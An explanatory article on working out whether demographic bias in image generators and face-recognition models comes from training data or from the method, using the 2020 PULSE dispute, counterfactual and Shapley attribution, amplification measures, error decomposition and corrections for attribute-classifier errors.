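# Training data or algorithm: how to find the source of demographic bias in an image model

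## What counts as data and what counts as the algorithm in an image model

Demographic bias in an image model is a difference in how the model depicts or serves groups of people. An image generator, which makes new pictures, usually from a text prompt, may draw few women when a user asks for an engineer. A recognition model, which labels, matches or crops existing pictures, may make more errors on one group's faces than on another's. Both are examples of skew, a gap between the demographic make-up of a model's outputs, or its error rates across groups, and a stated point of comparison. Attribution means assigning all or part of a skew to a cause, such as the training pictures, the training method, the settings the model runs with or the words of the prompt. In June 2020, a program called PULSE set off a public argument among AI researchers about attribution.

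### The PULSE dispute

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to turn a small, blurred face into a sharp one. Many sharp faces shrink to the same coarse grid of pixels, and PULSE searches for one of them among the faces that an existing generator, StyleGAN, can produce. It does not recover the lost detail. The search begins at a random point in StyleGAN's latent space, the space of number lists from which StyleGAN builds its faces. At each step the program shrinks the current face, compares it with the blurred input and moves the point to reduce the difference. The Duke University team used 100 steps. PULSE itself is not trained, and all the faces it can return come from StyleGAN, which researchers at NVIDIA had trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of photographs of faces.

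On 19 June a Twitter user posted a notebook that let anyone try PULSE, and the next day another user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back a white man's face. Pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020). *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) later found a similar pattern when it ran PULSE on computer-generated faces. PULSE changed the perceived race (the race an observer or classifier would assign from appearance) of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces.

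Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE made everyone look white, he wrote, because FFHQ consists mainly of pictures of white people; if the same program had learned from Senegalese photographs, all its faces would look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Both tweets appear in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020). LeCun answered that he had never written that ML systems are biased "only" when data is biased. In the longer thread that The Gradient preserves, he also named the features, the architecture, the objective function and how a system is deployed as causes of bias. But he maintained that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data,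 and that data had become the main source of bias in general because modern networks learn their own features from raw input.

Gebru was arguing about harm and the society in which it happens, so retelling the dispute as a quarrel between "data" and "algorithm", as people often do, misrepresents her side. In a conference tutorial that month, quoted in VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, she argued that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". The technical case for the algorithm came mostly from others. Yoav Goldberg wrote that systems amplify even a small bias in their data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a model trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised average error, and might show more Black faces if it minimised median error. He may have the direction backwards, because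 a median sits with the majority while a mean moves some way towards the minority, but he is right that the choice of error measure can change who appears.

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several ways their own search might have caused it. They changed the region of latent space that the search could reach and restarted it from many random points, but neither seemed to have an effect. They also counted how often PULSE found any matching face, using 100 examples per group. It succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, a variation they judged too small to be the main cause. This count doesn't measure whether the match preserved the person's apparent race, because a white face counts as a match for a Black face if it shrinks to the right pixels. StyleGAN was the remaining explanation, and they quoted an earlier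 analysis by Joni Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of its faces looked white.

However, the artist Mario Klingemann reported more varied faces from the same pixelated Obama and the same StyleGAN when he started the search from different random places. His account of random restarts conflicts with the Duke team's. Neither account tests LeCun's claim, because neither Klingemann nor the Duke team retrained StyleGAN. LeCun's Senegal prediction also hints at the opposing view. A large majority in the dataset does not by itself explain why *everyone* would come out looking like the majority, so something in the method has to raise the majority's share to nearly all of the output. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) later showed with cats and dogs that PULSE does this, while another way of sampling from the same generator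 does not.

### The parts of an image generator

PULSE had two main parts, a trained generator and a search. A current text-to-image system has many more, and most of them don't fit well under either of the labels used on Twitter, "data" and "algorithm".

An image model begins with a collection of pictures, which everybody calls data. LAION-400M, a public collection that researchers still use widely, holds 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. But no model learns from a raw crawl. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a technical report, describes a generator whose developers start with billions of images and filter them more strictly as training goes on. One quality filter keeps about 34% of images at the middle stage and about 20% at the last. It combines simple pixel statistics, such as brightness, with scores from other trained models. Another program sorts the captions into about 285,000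 categories and thins out the common ones. Human raters then choose pictures for the final refinement, with half the score for aesthetics and a zero for flat casual snapshots. Algorithms and the raters' taste in photography therefore shaped the dataset. If a filter drops one group's photographs more often than another's, the resulting skew is in the data, but software caused it. The same difficulty came up in the 2020 argument, when LeCun recommended equalising how often each category appears during training and Alex Rubinsteyn replied, "But that's also an algorithmic choice."

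Captions count as data too. In older collections, they are the descriptions that web authors attached to their pictures, while in newer ones another model writes them. *JoyAI-Image* uses a vision-language model (one that takes in images and produces text) to write captions in four formats, then searches those captions for keywords to decide which images to throw out. *InternVL-U* (2026) adds portrait captions that detail facial features, expression and clothing. The captioning model's habits in describing people, such as when it mentions gender, therefore enter the next model's training data.

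The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image. One common choice, CLIP, consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions, trained together on image-caption pairs. Training moves the embedding, or list of numbers, for a picture closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. T5, another common choice, learned from text alone. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that builders of generators usually take a ready-made encoder and freeze it. Builders therefore treat the encoder as part of the "algorithm", but it has training data of its own. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found that the gender associations of CLIP models trained on that collection closely follow how often each word accompanies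 pictures of men or of women. If an encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, a builder can balance the generator's own training pictures perfectly without changing that association.

The encoder's numbers go to the denoiser, the core of a diffusion model. Such a model learns by undoing damage. During training, software mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportions that depend on a step number $t$, which *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) writes as

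$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the picture disappears into the noise. The denoiser receives the noisy image, the step number and the encoded caption, and training adjusts it until it predicts the noise well. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image and expand the result at the end. Smith and colleagues suspect that the compression also contributes to bias, because it favours features that are frequent in its training pictures and so may lose detail in less common skin tones.

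The network's design and training objective are clearly part of the algorithm. The trained weights are harder to classify because both the data and the training method shape them. Specialists also disagree about which component of the model the bias comes from. *LightFair* (2025) traces it to the text encoder and finds that the denoiser amplifies it. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) points to earlier work that found gender bias inside the denoiser regardless of the text input, and argues that the two components share one entangled representation. Training also continues after the main run. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists a middle phase, then fine-tuning on selected examples, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings (data) change the model through an update rule (algorithm).

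The remaining parts act only when somebody asks for a picture. The sampler is the procedure that runs the denoiser: how many steps it takes, how large they are, whether it adds fresh noise on the way. Nobody calls this data, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that a change of sampler or of its settings can reduce a model's bias with no retraining. The guidance scale $w$ controls how strongly the prompt steers the result. At each step the system runs the denoiser twice, once with the encoded prompt $c$ and once with the encoding of an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

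$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The guidance weight $w$ is a setting, but it strengthens everything the trained model associates with the prompt. If the model associates "engineer" with men, a higher $w$ may skew the images further toward men.

Finally, the prompt that reaches the encoder may not be the one the user typed. Models that learned from long captions work poorly with short requests, so *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a video generator that uses a language model to expand each request first. A language model that expands "a nurse at work" has to invent details, possibly including the nurse's gender. This adds another model with its own training data. Smith and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which software detects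 a neutral job title and appends a randomly chosen demographic description. From outside, both kinds of prompt rewriting look like behaviour of the image model.

### The parts of a recognition model

A recognition model, which learns from labelled pictures, has fewer parts, but they are not much easier to divide into "data" and "algorithm". *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two imaginary engineers to show that "biased data" can refer to different problems. One engineer's smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague's model predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it scores women low. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes because the problem is in the ratings themselves.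 Both engineers had biased data in the ordinary sense, but only the first had too little of it. The second engineer's real mistake was a design decision, which was to use human opinion as the model's target.

The training objective, usually the average error over all examples, counts as part of the algorithm. An average gives a group in 5% of the pictures about 5% of the influence, so Suresh and Guttag expect the model to perform worse on that group even when the sample matches the population exactly. Including every picture of the group twice changes the data, and counting the error on each one twice changes the algorithm, but both have the same effect on the objective.

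LeCun argued in 2020 that choosing one standard architecture, or network layout, over another does not favour any kind of person. Maxim Raginsky objected to the general claim that data is the main source of bias, arguing that what a system learns depends on how architecture, data, loss and training procedure interact. The last component is the decision threshold, which in a face-matching system is the similarity score above which the system declares a match. The threshold is purely a setting chosen by the operator, and moving it changes the error rates at once. However, operators tend to choose it by looking at results on test images, so a test set with few members of some group yields a threshold that suits everybody else.

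### A definition that does not depend on the labels

A skew is due to a factor to the extent that it would change if that factor were changed and the rest held fixed. The factor can be a set of pictures, a filter, an encoder, a sampler setting or a word in the prompt. Asking how much the skew would change is more useful than asking "data or algorithm?", because the answer doesn't depend on what the factor is called. If $S(D,M)$ is the skew of a system with data $D$ and method $M$, then the part due to the data, relative to a replacement $D'$, is $S(D,M)-S(D',M)$.

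Attributing bias to the data or the algorithm requires specifying what would replace it. LeCun's replacement was a dataset from Senegal, and a racially balanced one would make a different experiment with a different answer. The effects of replacing each part also need not add up to the total bias. Suppose a PULSE-like system is trained on data that is 70% white and its output is 90% white. Compared with equal shares of white and non-white faces, the output is skewed by 40 points. Balanced data with the same search gives 50% white, so 40 points are due to the data. The original data with a search that merely reproduces its proportions gives 70% white, so 20 points are due to the search. The two effects total 60 points, more than the 40-point skew, because the search can only exaggerate an imbalance already in the data. Changing either part removes that exaggeration, so its 20 points are counted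 twice. An auditor who reports that a bias is "half data, half algorithm" has usually assumed that the two effects add up to the total.

On this reading, LeCun was proposing to swap the dataset and Klingemann to swap the search, and both could be right. Gebru's objection is different because swapping components cannot show whether a tool does harm or whether anyone should have released it.

In practice, it is hard to change one component while holding the rest fixed. Changing the captions means training a new denoiser. Swapping in an unfamiliar encoder gives the old denoiser inputs it wasn't trained to use. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* reports that correcting only the encoder or only the denoiser improves the group shares but makes the images less coherent.

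Finding the source of a bias is worthwhile because it determines the remedy. New data helps the engineer with the smile detector but wastes her colleague's time. Retraining a large generator from scratch is often too expensive, as Smith and colleagues note, while changing a sampler setting costs almost nothing. Adding "female" to a prompt is also inexpensive, but it leaves the model's associations unchanged for the next user.

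The distinction between data and algorithm also affects who is responsible. NVIDIA's researchers compiled FFHQ and trained StyleGAN, Menon and colleagues at Duke wrote the PULSE search, and a Twitter user outside both groups put the demonstration online. LeCun suggested that engineers who deploy a product need to take more care over data than researchers do. Charles Isbell answered that this excuses algorithm designers from examining their own assumptions. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test for the problem was itself negligent. The Duke team had evaluated PULSE on CelebA HQ, a standard set of celebrity photographs, and the search found a match every time. Their own documentation puts that set at almost 90% white.

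## Stating the claim: skewed compared with what, and because of what

Before anyone can attribute a skew to the data or to anything else, they have to state its size and direction, both of which depend on the point of comparison. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. In the pictures from version 1.5, 65% of nurses were women. That is 15 percentage points above an equal share, but 22 points below the actual share of women among registered nurses in the United States, 87%.

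### Equal shares, the workforce and the training data

The target distribution is the demographic make-up that an auditor treats as unskewed. The usual choice is parity, meaning equal shares for each group. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found several definitions of bias and no common way to measure it, although most papers reported some form of parity. Parity needs no outside statistics and gives the same target in every country, but it ignores the actual make-up of each occupation. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 98% of pilots as men, which is 48 points from parity but only 7 points from the American workforce, where 91% of pilots are men. Which gap matters depends on what the pictures are for, so no experiment can settle it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose equal shares, a region's proportions,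 the world's or some other mix as the target, and a language model rewrites the prompt to produce it.

An auditor still has to choose which workforce statistic to use, even though such statistics look more objective. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of a "cleaner" with a workforce that is 46% female. That figure averages janitors (about 29% female) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Their models drew women in 8–20% of these pictures, so the shortfall is 9–21 percentage points if "cleaner" means a janitor and 69–81 points if it means a housekeeper. "Scientist" has the same problem, since about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists are women.

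The size of the skew also depends on which country's workforce the pictures are compared with. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, found that commercial generators drew men in 93.0% of pictures of stereotypically male professions. Men hold 81.1% of those jobs in the United States and 84.5% worldwide, so the excess is 11.9 points by the American figure and 8.5 by the global one. These results support Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, but his results for stereotypically female professions do not. There the models drew men 22.5% of the time, against 17.0% in the American figures and 19.7% in the global ones, so the pictures were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. (Contreras works for Aymara, whose software ran the test, and he collected the labour figures by asking four language models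 to find them.) Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared pictures with German employment statistics and found no increase in bias, unlike earlier work that used American statistics. They also tested different models and could match occupations to the German categories only loosely, so the change of country may be just part of the reason for the different result.

A model can also tend to show more women in the occupations where women hold a larger share of jobs, yet still get the proportions wrong. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared pictures from DALL-E 2 with American statistics for 43 occupations. The share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of the real share for only eight occupations, although the two sets of shares had a correlation of 0.84.

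None of these comparisons can show whether a model copied the bias in its training data or amplified it. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found that a classifier labelled 99% of the software developers in Stable Diffusion's images as white, while 56% of American developers identified as white. They called this near-total stereotype amplification. *How I Met Your Bias* points out that the comparison doesn't show whether the model added any bias beyond what was in its data. If 99% of the developers in the training images also looked white, the model reproduced the proportion it was trained on.

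Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had people label the faces in the top 100 Google Images results for each of thousands of social categories, and matched 685 occupations to American labour statistics. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the images averaged 0.15 and the workforce 0.08, or roughly 57.5% and 54% men. A generator that copied such pictures exactly would therefore look like an amplifier when compared with the workforce. But that gap is only 3.5 points, while Gupta and Brown's four models fell short of the workforce share of women by 20 to 31 points on average. The general maleness of web pictures is unlikely to explain a shortfall of that size, though this comparison doesn't rule out copying, because search results are not a training set and the two studies cover different occupations.

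To find out whether a model amplifies, an auditor has to compare its output with its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure amplification for an occupation as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|,$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures. If 25% of the engineers in the training set are women and 10% of the generated ones are, then $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. They leave out occupations that lean towards men in one set and towards women in the other, where the formula would treat a reversal as little or no change. The comparison requires access to the training data, and $T$ can move a great deal with the choice of captions to count. It also can't show whether the data were acceptable to begin with: a model trained on pictures of men alone has zero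 amplification if it draws only men.

### Splitting the gap by subtraction

An auditor who knows the training share can combine it with a target. Let $o$ be a group's share of the output, $d$ its share of the training data and $t$ its target share. Then

$$o - t = (o - d) + (d - t).$$

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias of the data as $d - t$ and the bias of the output as $o - t$, where $t$ is the target. Subtracting one from the other cancels the target, so auditors with different ideas of fairness can still agree on amplification, the shift from training data to output.

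Take an invented generator that draws women in 12% of its pictures of surgeons. Women make up 30% of the surgeons in its training data, and the auditor's target is 50%. The equation gives

$$12 - 50 = (12 - 30) + (30 - 50), \quad\text{or}\quad -38 = -18 - 20.$$

If the target is instead 22%, the figure Gupta and Brown use for the share of American surgeons who are women, the gap becomes $-10 = -18 + 8$. The share of women still falls 18 points between the data and the model's output, but the data are now 8 points above the target instead of 20 below it. An auditor would therefore conclude that the data widen the gap under the first target but narrow it under the second, even though the data haven't changed.

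The first calculation doesn't show that 20 points came from the data and 18 from the algorithm, because its equation holds for any three numbers. The 18 points include everything that separates the training pictures from the final count: the training objective, a text encoder with training data of its own, the guidance scale, the wording of the prompts and any mistakes in labelling the people. Balancing the data would not necessarily reduce the skew by 20 points, because the encoder may still associate "surgeon" with men. Measuring the effect of balanced data requires changing the data and training the model again.

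### When two causes overlap

Suppose the auditor can do this, and can also change the method so that the model reproduces the proportions in its data. The two changes give four versions of the invented generator:

| Training data | Method | Women among surgeons | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12% | 38 points |
| Original | Changed | 30% | 20 points |
| Balanced | Original | 50% | 0 points |
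| Balanced | Changed | 50% | 0 points |

Balancing the data alone removes all 38 points and changing the method alone removes 18, so the two effects overlap, as they did in the PULSE-like example. An auditor who changes the data first will attribute all 38 points to the data, while one who changes the method first will attribute 18 to the method and 20 to the data. Both measure correctly, but they attribute the 18 points of exaggeration to whichever change they made first. The subtraction in the surgeon example gave the same 20 and 18, so reading it as a causal split assumes that the method changes first.

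Banks meet the same difficulty when a forecast of credit losses moves from one year to the next and several inputs have changed at once. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the common practice of replacing one input at a time and recording each movement. Every order of replacement accounts for the whole change, but different orders can assign very different amounts to the same input. One remedy is to average over all the orders. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a cooperative game might share their winnings. For a system with $k$ parts, the share of part $i$ is

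$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $k!$ possible orders, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts changed before part $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the number of points removed by changing a given set of parts. With two parts there are two orders, so the data's share is $(38+20)/2 = 29$ points and the method's is $(0+18)/2 = 9$.

These shares always add up to the total, and no one has to justify a particular order. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used them to divide a change in an average among its causes, and noted that a share can be negative, as when one part of a system counteracts a skew that the others produce. But no change to the invented generator would remove 29 points. Balancing the data removes 38 if the method is still the original one and 20 if it is not. The 29 is the average of these two figures, and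 it gives each cause half of the 18 points they produce jointly. That equal split is a convention for sharing credit, not something the auditor measured.

The shares also depend on how the auditor divides the system. Suppose the changed method combines a new training objective with a lower guidance scale, and either one alone is enough to stop the exaggeration. If the auditor lists them separately, three causes share the 18 points and each gets 6. The data's share then falls from 29 to 26, although the generator is the same. Mei and Lin warn that grouping changes the answer and advise fixing the groups before looking at any results.

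Another obstacle is the number of systems an exact calculation requires. It needs every combination of old and new parts, which means $2^k$ systems for $k$ parts: eight for three parts and 1,024 for ten. For an image generator, many of these combinations require a separate training run, and some may not work at all. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that needs fewer combinations because it follows one fixed path through the causes. Developers collect pictures before they train an image model, and train it before anyone generates images, but this sequence gives no reason to credit the parts in the same order.

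If the auditor has all four results in the table, publishing them is better than publishing an average. A developer who can rebalance the data learns from them that rebalancing alone would be enough. A developer who licensed a finished model and can only adjust its settings needs the figure of 18, because the average of 9 would be misleading.

### Splitting a gap in error rates

For a recognition model, the target is usually equal error rates, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity. The Shapley approach applies here too, but another method divides the gap by kind of error. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) separate each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. "Bias" here is a statistical term for one kind of error and doesn't itself refer to demographics.

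Noise is the error that even the best possible program would make with the same inputs. If two people's photographs are so dark that they produce the same pixels, no software can tell them apart. To define the other two terms, imagine training the same kind of model many times on different random samples of the same size, and letting the resulting models vote on each picture. Bias is the error of the majority vote compared with the best possible prediction. Variance measures how often a single model departs from the majority. For a yes-or-no task it can count in a group's favour, because a model that disagrees with a wrong majority is right. Write $\Delta_N$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_V$ for the differences between two groups in average noise, bias and variance. The gap between their error rates is then

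$$\big|\Delta_N + \Delta_B + \Delta_V\big|.$$

The differences can cancel. Two groups may have the same error rate because one has worse photographs and the other has fewer of them.

Each term points to a different remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too simple to fit both groups, so a more flexible one may help. A difference in variance suggests that one group has too few examples or more varied ones, and calls for more data from that group. A difference in noise means the inputs carry less information about one group, and the remedy is to measure those inputs more accurately or to measure different ones. For a face-recognition system, that might mean sharper or better-lit photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs, a model without new information can equalise the expected error rates only by doing worse than the best possible prediction.

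To estimate how much more data would help, they train the model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. The curve usually falls quickly and then flattens, and they fit it with

$$\overline\gamma_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training examples from group $a$. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The constant $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and it combines noise with whatever bias is left. The curve therefore separates errors that more data can cure from errors it can't, but it does not separate a weak model from poor inputs. For that, the auditor can try a different model on the same data. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when the auditor compares the two models. Variance can be estimated directly, by training on resampled data and recording how much the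 predictions differ.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 32,561 American census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 points, which the fitted curves predicted would shrink to about 4 points with unlimited data. It also wrongly labelled 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women as high earners. For this error, the curves predicted a gap of about 8 points with unlimited data, almost exactly the existing one, so collecting more of the same records would not have narrowed it. In a set of book reviews, they estimated that more examples from the less represented author gender might eliminate the gap.

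Estimates of noise are much less reliable. One method put the irreducible error in the census task at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another put it at no more than 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. Men's incomes were harder to predict under both methods, but the ranges don't overlap for either sex. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate of noise is guaranteed without further assumptions about the data.

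A small sample of a group does not always make a model less accurate for that group. In records of 25,879 intensive-care patients, 70.8% were white and 3.4% Hispanic, yet the model that predicted deaths was most accurate for Hispanic patients.

None of the three examples uses images, though *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies the same decomposition to image classifiers. The terms also don't correspond to "data" and "algorithm", because variance depends on both the sample and the flexibility of the model. The most serious limit is that Chen and colleagues assume the labels are correct and exclude historical bias in them. Suresh and Guttag's hiring model learned from people's unfair ratings of women. It could have equal noise, bias and variance for both sexes and still be unfair, because the method checks predictions against those same ratings.

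### Writing the claim down

"The bias comes from the training data" is too vague to test. A testable version names the system, the attribute, the inputs, the comparison and the factor that the auditor would change, and it predicts a result. Two invented claims might read as follows:

| Part of the claim | Image generator | Face-recognition system |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 2.1, with sampler and guidance scale recorded | Version 4, with decision threshold recorded |
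| Attribute | Perceived gender | Perceived skin tone, lighter or darker |
| Prompts or images | "A photo of a surgeon", 1,000 pictures | 5,000 matched pairs of passport photographs |
| Comparison | 50% women | Equal rates of missed matches |
| Factor changed | Equal numbers of women and men among the training surgeons, all else fixed | Twice as many training photographs of darker-skinned people, all else fixed |
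| Predicted result | Women rise from 12% to at least 40% | The gap falls by at least half |

The model version matters because one product name can cover quite different models. Gupta and Brown found 81.0% men in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 70.1% in those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The prediction matters because a claim that fits every possible result doesn't explain the skew.

LeCun's remark about PULSE meets most of these conditions. He named the program, the attribute and the replacement dataset, and he predicted a result. If someone had retrained StyleGAN on photographs from Senegal, left the search unchanged and still got white faces, he would have been wrong.

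## Checking the tool that counts the people in the images

In the invented claim about surgeons, women appear in 12% of the generator's pictures. In a real audit, software would usually measure that figure. Most auditors use an attribute classifier, a model that labels the perceived gender, race or age of the people in an image. A classifier that mislabels women as men can make a balanced generator look biased, and changing the generator's training data will not correct the classifier's errors.

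### From pictures to a percentage

In a typical count, software detects the people in each picture, discards the pictures it can't use, labels the people in the rest and adds up the labels.

Detectors miss people and sometimes find people who aren't there. When Girrbach and colleagues had an annotator check 200 images from LAION-400M, the detector had missed somebody in 7.5% of them and put a box around a non-human object in another 10%. Missed people change each group's measured share only if the detector misses one group more often, which might happen if a generator tends to put women in the background. To avoid losing pictures, Gupta and Brown set DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, to return a label whether or not it finds a face. They report a face in all 8,100 of their pictures, but with that setting DeepFace would assign a gender even to a picture with no people in it.

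Discarding unreadable pictures is riskier, because they are rarely a random selection. In *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in image generators, a vision-language model answers questions about each person's sex, race and age. If the answer is "unknown", the program clears the history and asks again, and it drops the picture if repeated attempts fail. Suppose a generator draws 20 women and 80 men as surgeons, and masks and caps make half the women but only a tenth of the men unreadable. The auditor then counts 10 women in 82 pictures and reports 12% instead of 20%. Publishing the number of discarded pictures would reveal the problem. With 18 discarded, the true share could be anywhere from 10%, if they all show men, to 28%, if they all show women.

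Labelling errors can follow the same stereotype that is being tested. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If a classifier associates hard hats with men, it will count too many men in images of engineers, even if the generator drew men and women equally often.

Even the final sum requires choosing whether to count pictures or people. If 90 pictures show one man each and 10 show a man with four women, then women appear in 10% of the pictures but make up 29% of the people.

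### Correcting for the classifier's errors

An auditor who knows how often the classifier errs can correct the count. Let $p$ be the true share of women and $m$ the measured share. The true-positive rate $t$ is the proportion of women whom the classifier labels as women, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the proportion of men whom it labels as women. The measured share mixes correct and incorrect labels, so $m = tp + f(1-p)$, and therefore

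$$p = \frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

With a measured share of 12% women and a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 3% gives a true share of $(12-3)/(90-3)$, or about 10.3%. If the false-positive rate is 8%, the true share is $(12-8)/(90-8)$, or about 4.9%, and nearly eight of every twelve "women" in the count are mislabelled men. The false-positive rate matters so much because the generator draws mostly men, so even a small error rate among them adds many men to the count of women. A false-positive rate above 12% would give a negative share, a sign that the error rates don't fit these pictures.

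Even an accurate classifier can need this correction, though researchers building fairer generators long assumed otherwise. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this by paying crowd workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, a successor to the generator in PULSE. A classifier that was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men labeled only 61.0% of the faces as women, a relative error of 4.98%. The correction gives $(61.0-1.7)/(94.7-1.7)$, or 63.8%, which cuts the error to 0.62%. A weaker classifier, right for 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, labeled 53.2% as women, so an auditor who trusted it would have called the generator nearly balanced. The correction raises that figure to 63.6%.

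Teo and colleagues called their method CLEAM and argued that it cast doubt on earlier work. The claimed relative improvements in fairness from three published techniques were 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the 4.98% error. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the classifier's errors can't create an improvement if an auditor uses the same classifier before and after a change and its error rates stay the same. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by $t-f$, which makes an improvement look smaller.

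Labeling errors can also hide part of a skew in a recognition model, where an auditor compares error rates between groups and may need software to assign people to those groups. Suppose a face-matching system fails for 2% of one group and 10% of another, and 15% of the people under each label belong to the other group. The auditor will measure error rates of 3.2% and 8.8%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of 8. This assumes that labeling errors and matching errors are unrelated. If dark photographs cause both, the measured gap may be too wide.

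### How many pictures are enough

Even with a perfect classifier, the count would have sampling error, because another batch of pictures would contain a different number of women. If an auditor generates 100 pictures and counts 12 women, the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 20%. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Applying the correction to both ends, with a 3% false-positive rate, gives about 4% to 20%.

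This range still treats the error rates as exact, but they also come from a sample. An auditor who tests the classifier on 100 pictures of men and finds three mislabelled has a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5% for the false-positive rate, so the test can't distinguish the 3% rate in the example from the 8% rate. With 10,000 pictures and 1,200 apparent women, the sampling interval shrinks to 11.4–12.6%, but the true share could still be 10.3% if the false-positive rate is 3%, or 4.9% if it is 8%. Spending an afternoon labelling more pictures by hand is therefore often better than generating thousands of new ones.

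Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each occupation and model, for a margin of error of about 9.8 points when the shares are near 50%. Of their 80 combinations of occupation and model, 16 were within that margin of parity, and they treat those results as only indicative. For a preliminary comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, they used 20 pictures per occupation, with margins of about 20 points. With 80 combinations, we should expect about four of the 95% intervals to miss the true value by chance.

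### Testing classifiers on generated faces

The correction needs error rates for the pictures in the audit, but classifier developers usually publish accuracy on real photographs. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each prompt named a race and a gender, and most added a trait such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". They cropped the pictures to the face and checked whether three classifiers returned the gender in the prompt. On the faces from version 2.1 with no added trait, DeepFace was right for 99.6% of men but 51.1% of women. On faces from the newer version 3.5, it was right for all the men and 76.5% of the women. FairFace, a classifier that many auditors use, was right for 96.8% of women and 98.9% of men on the older version and made almost no errors on the newer one.

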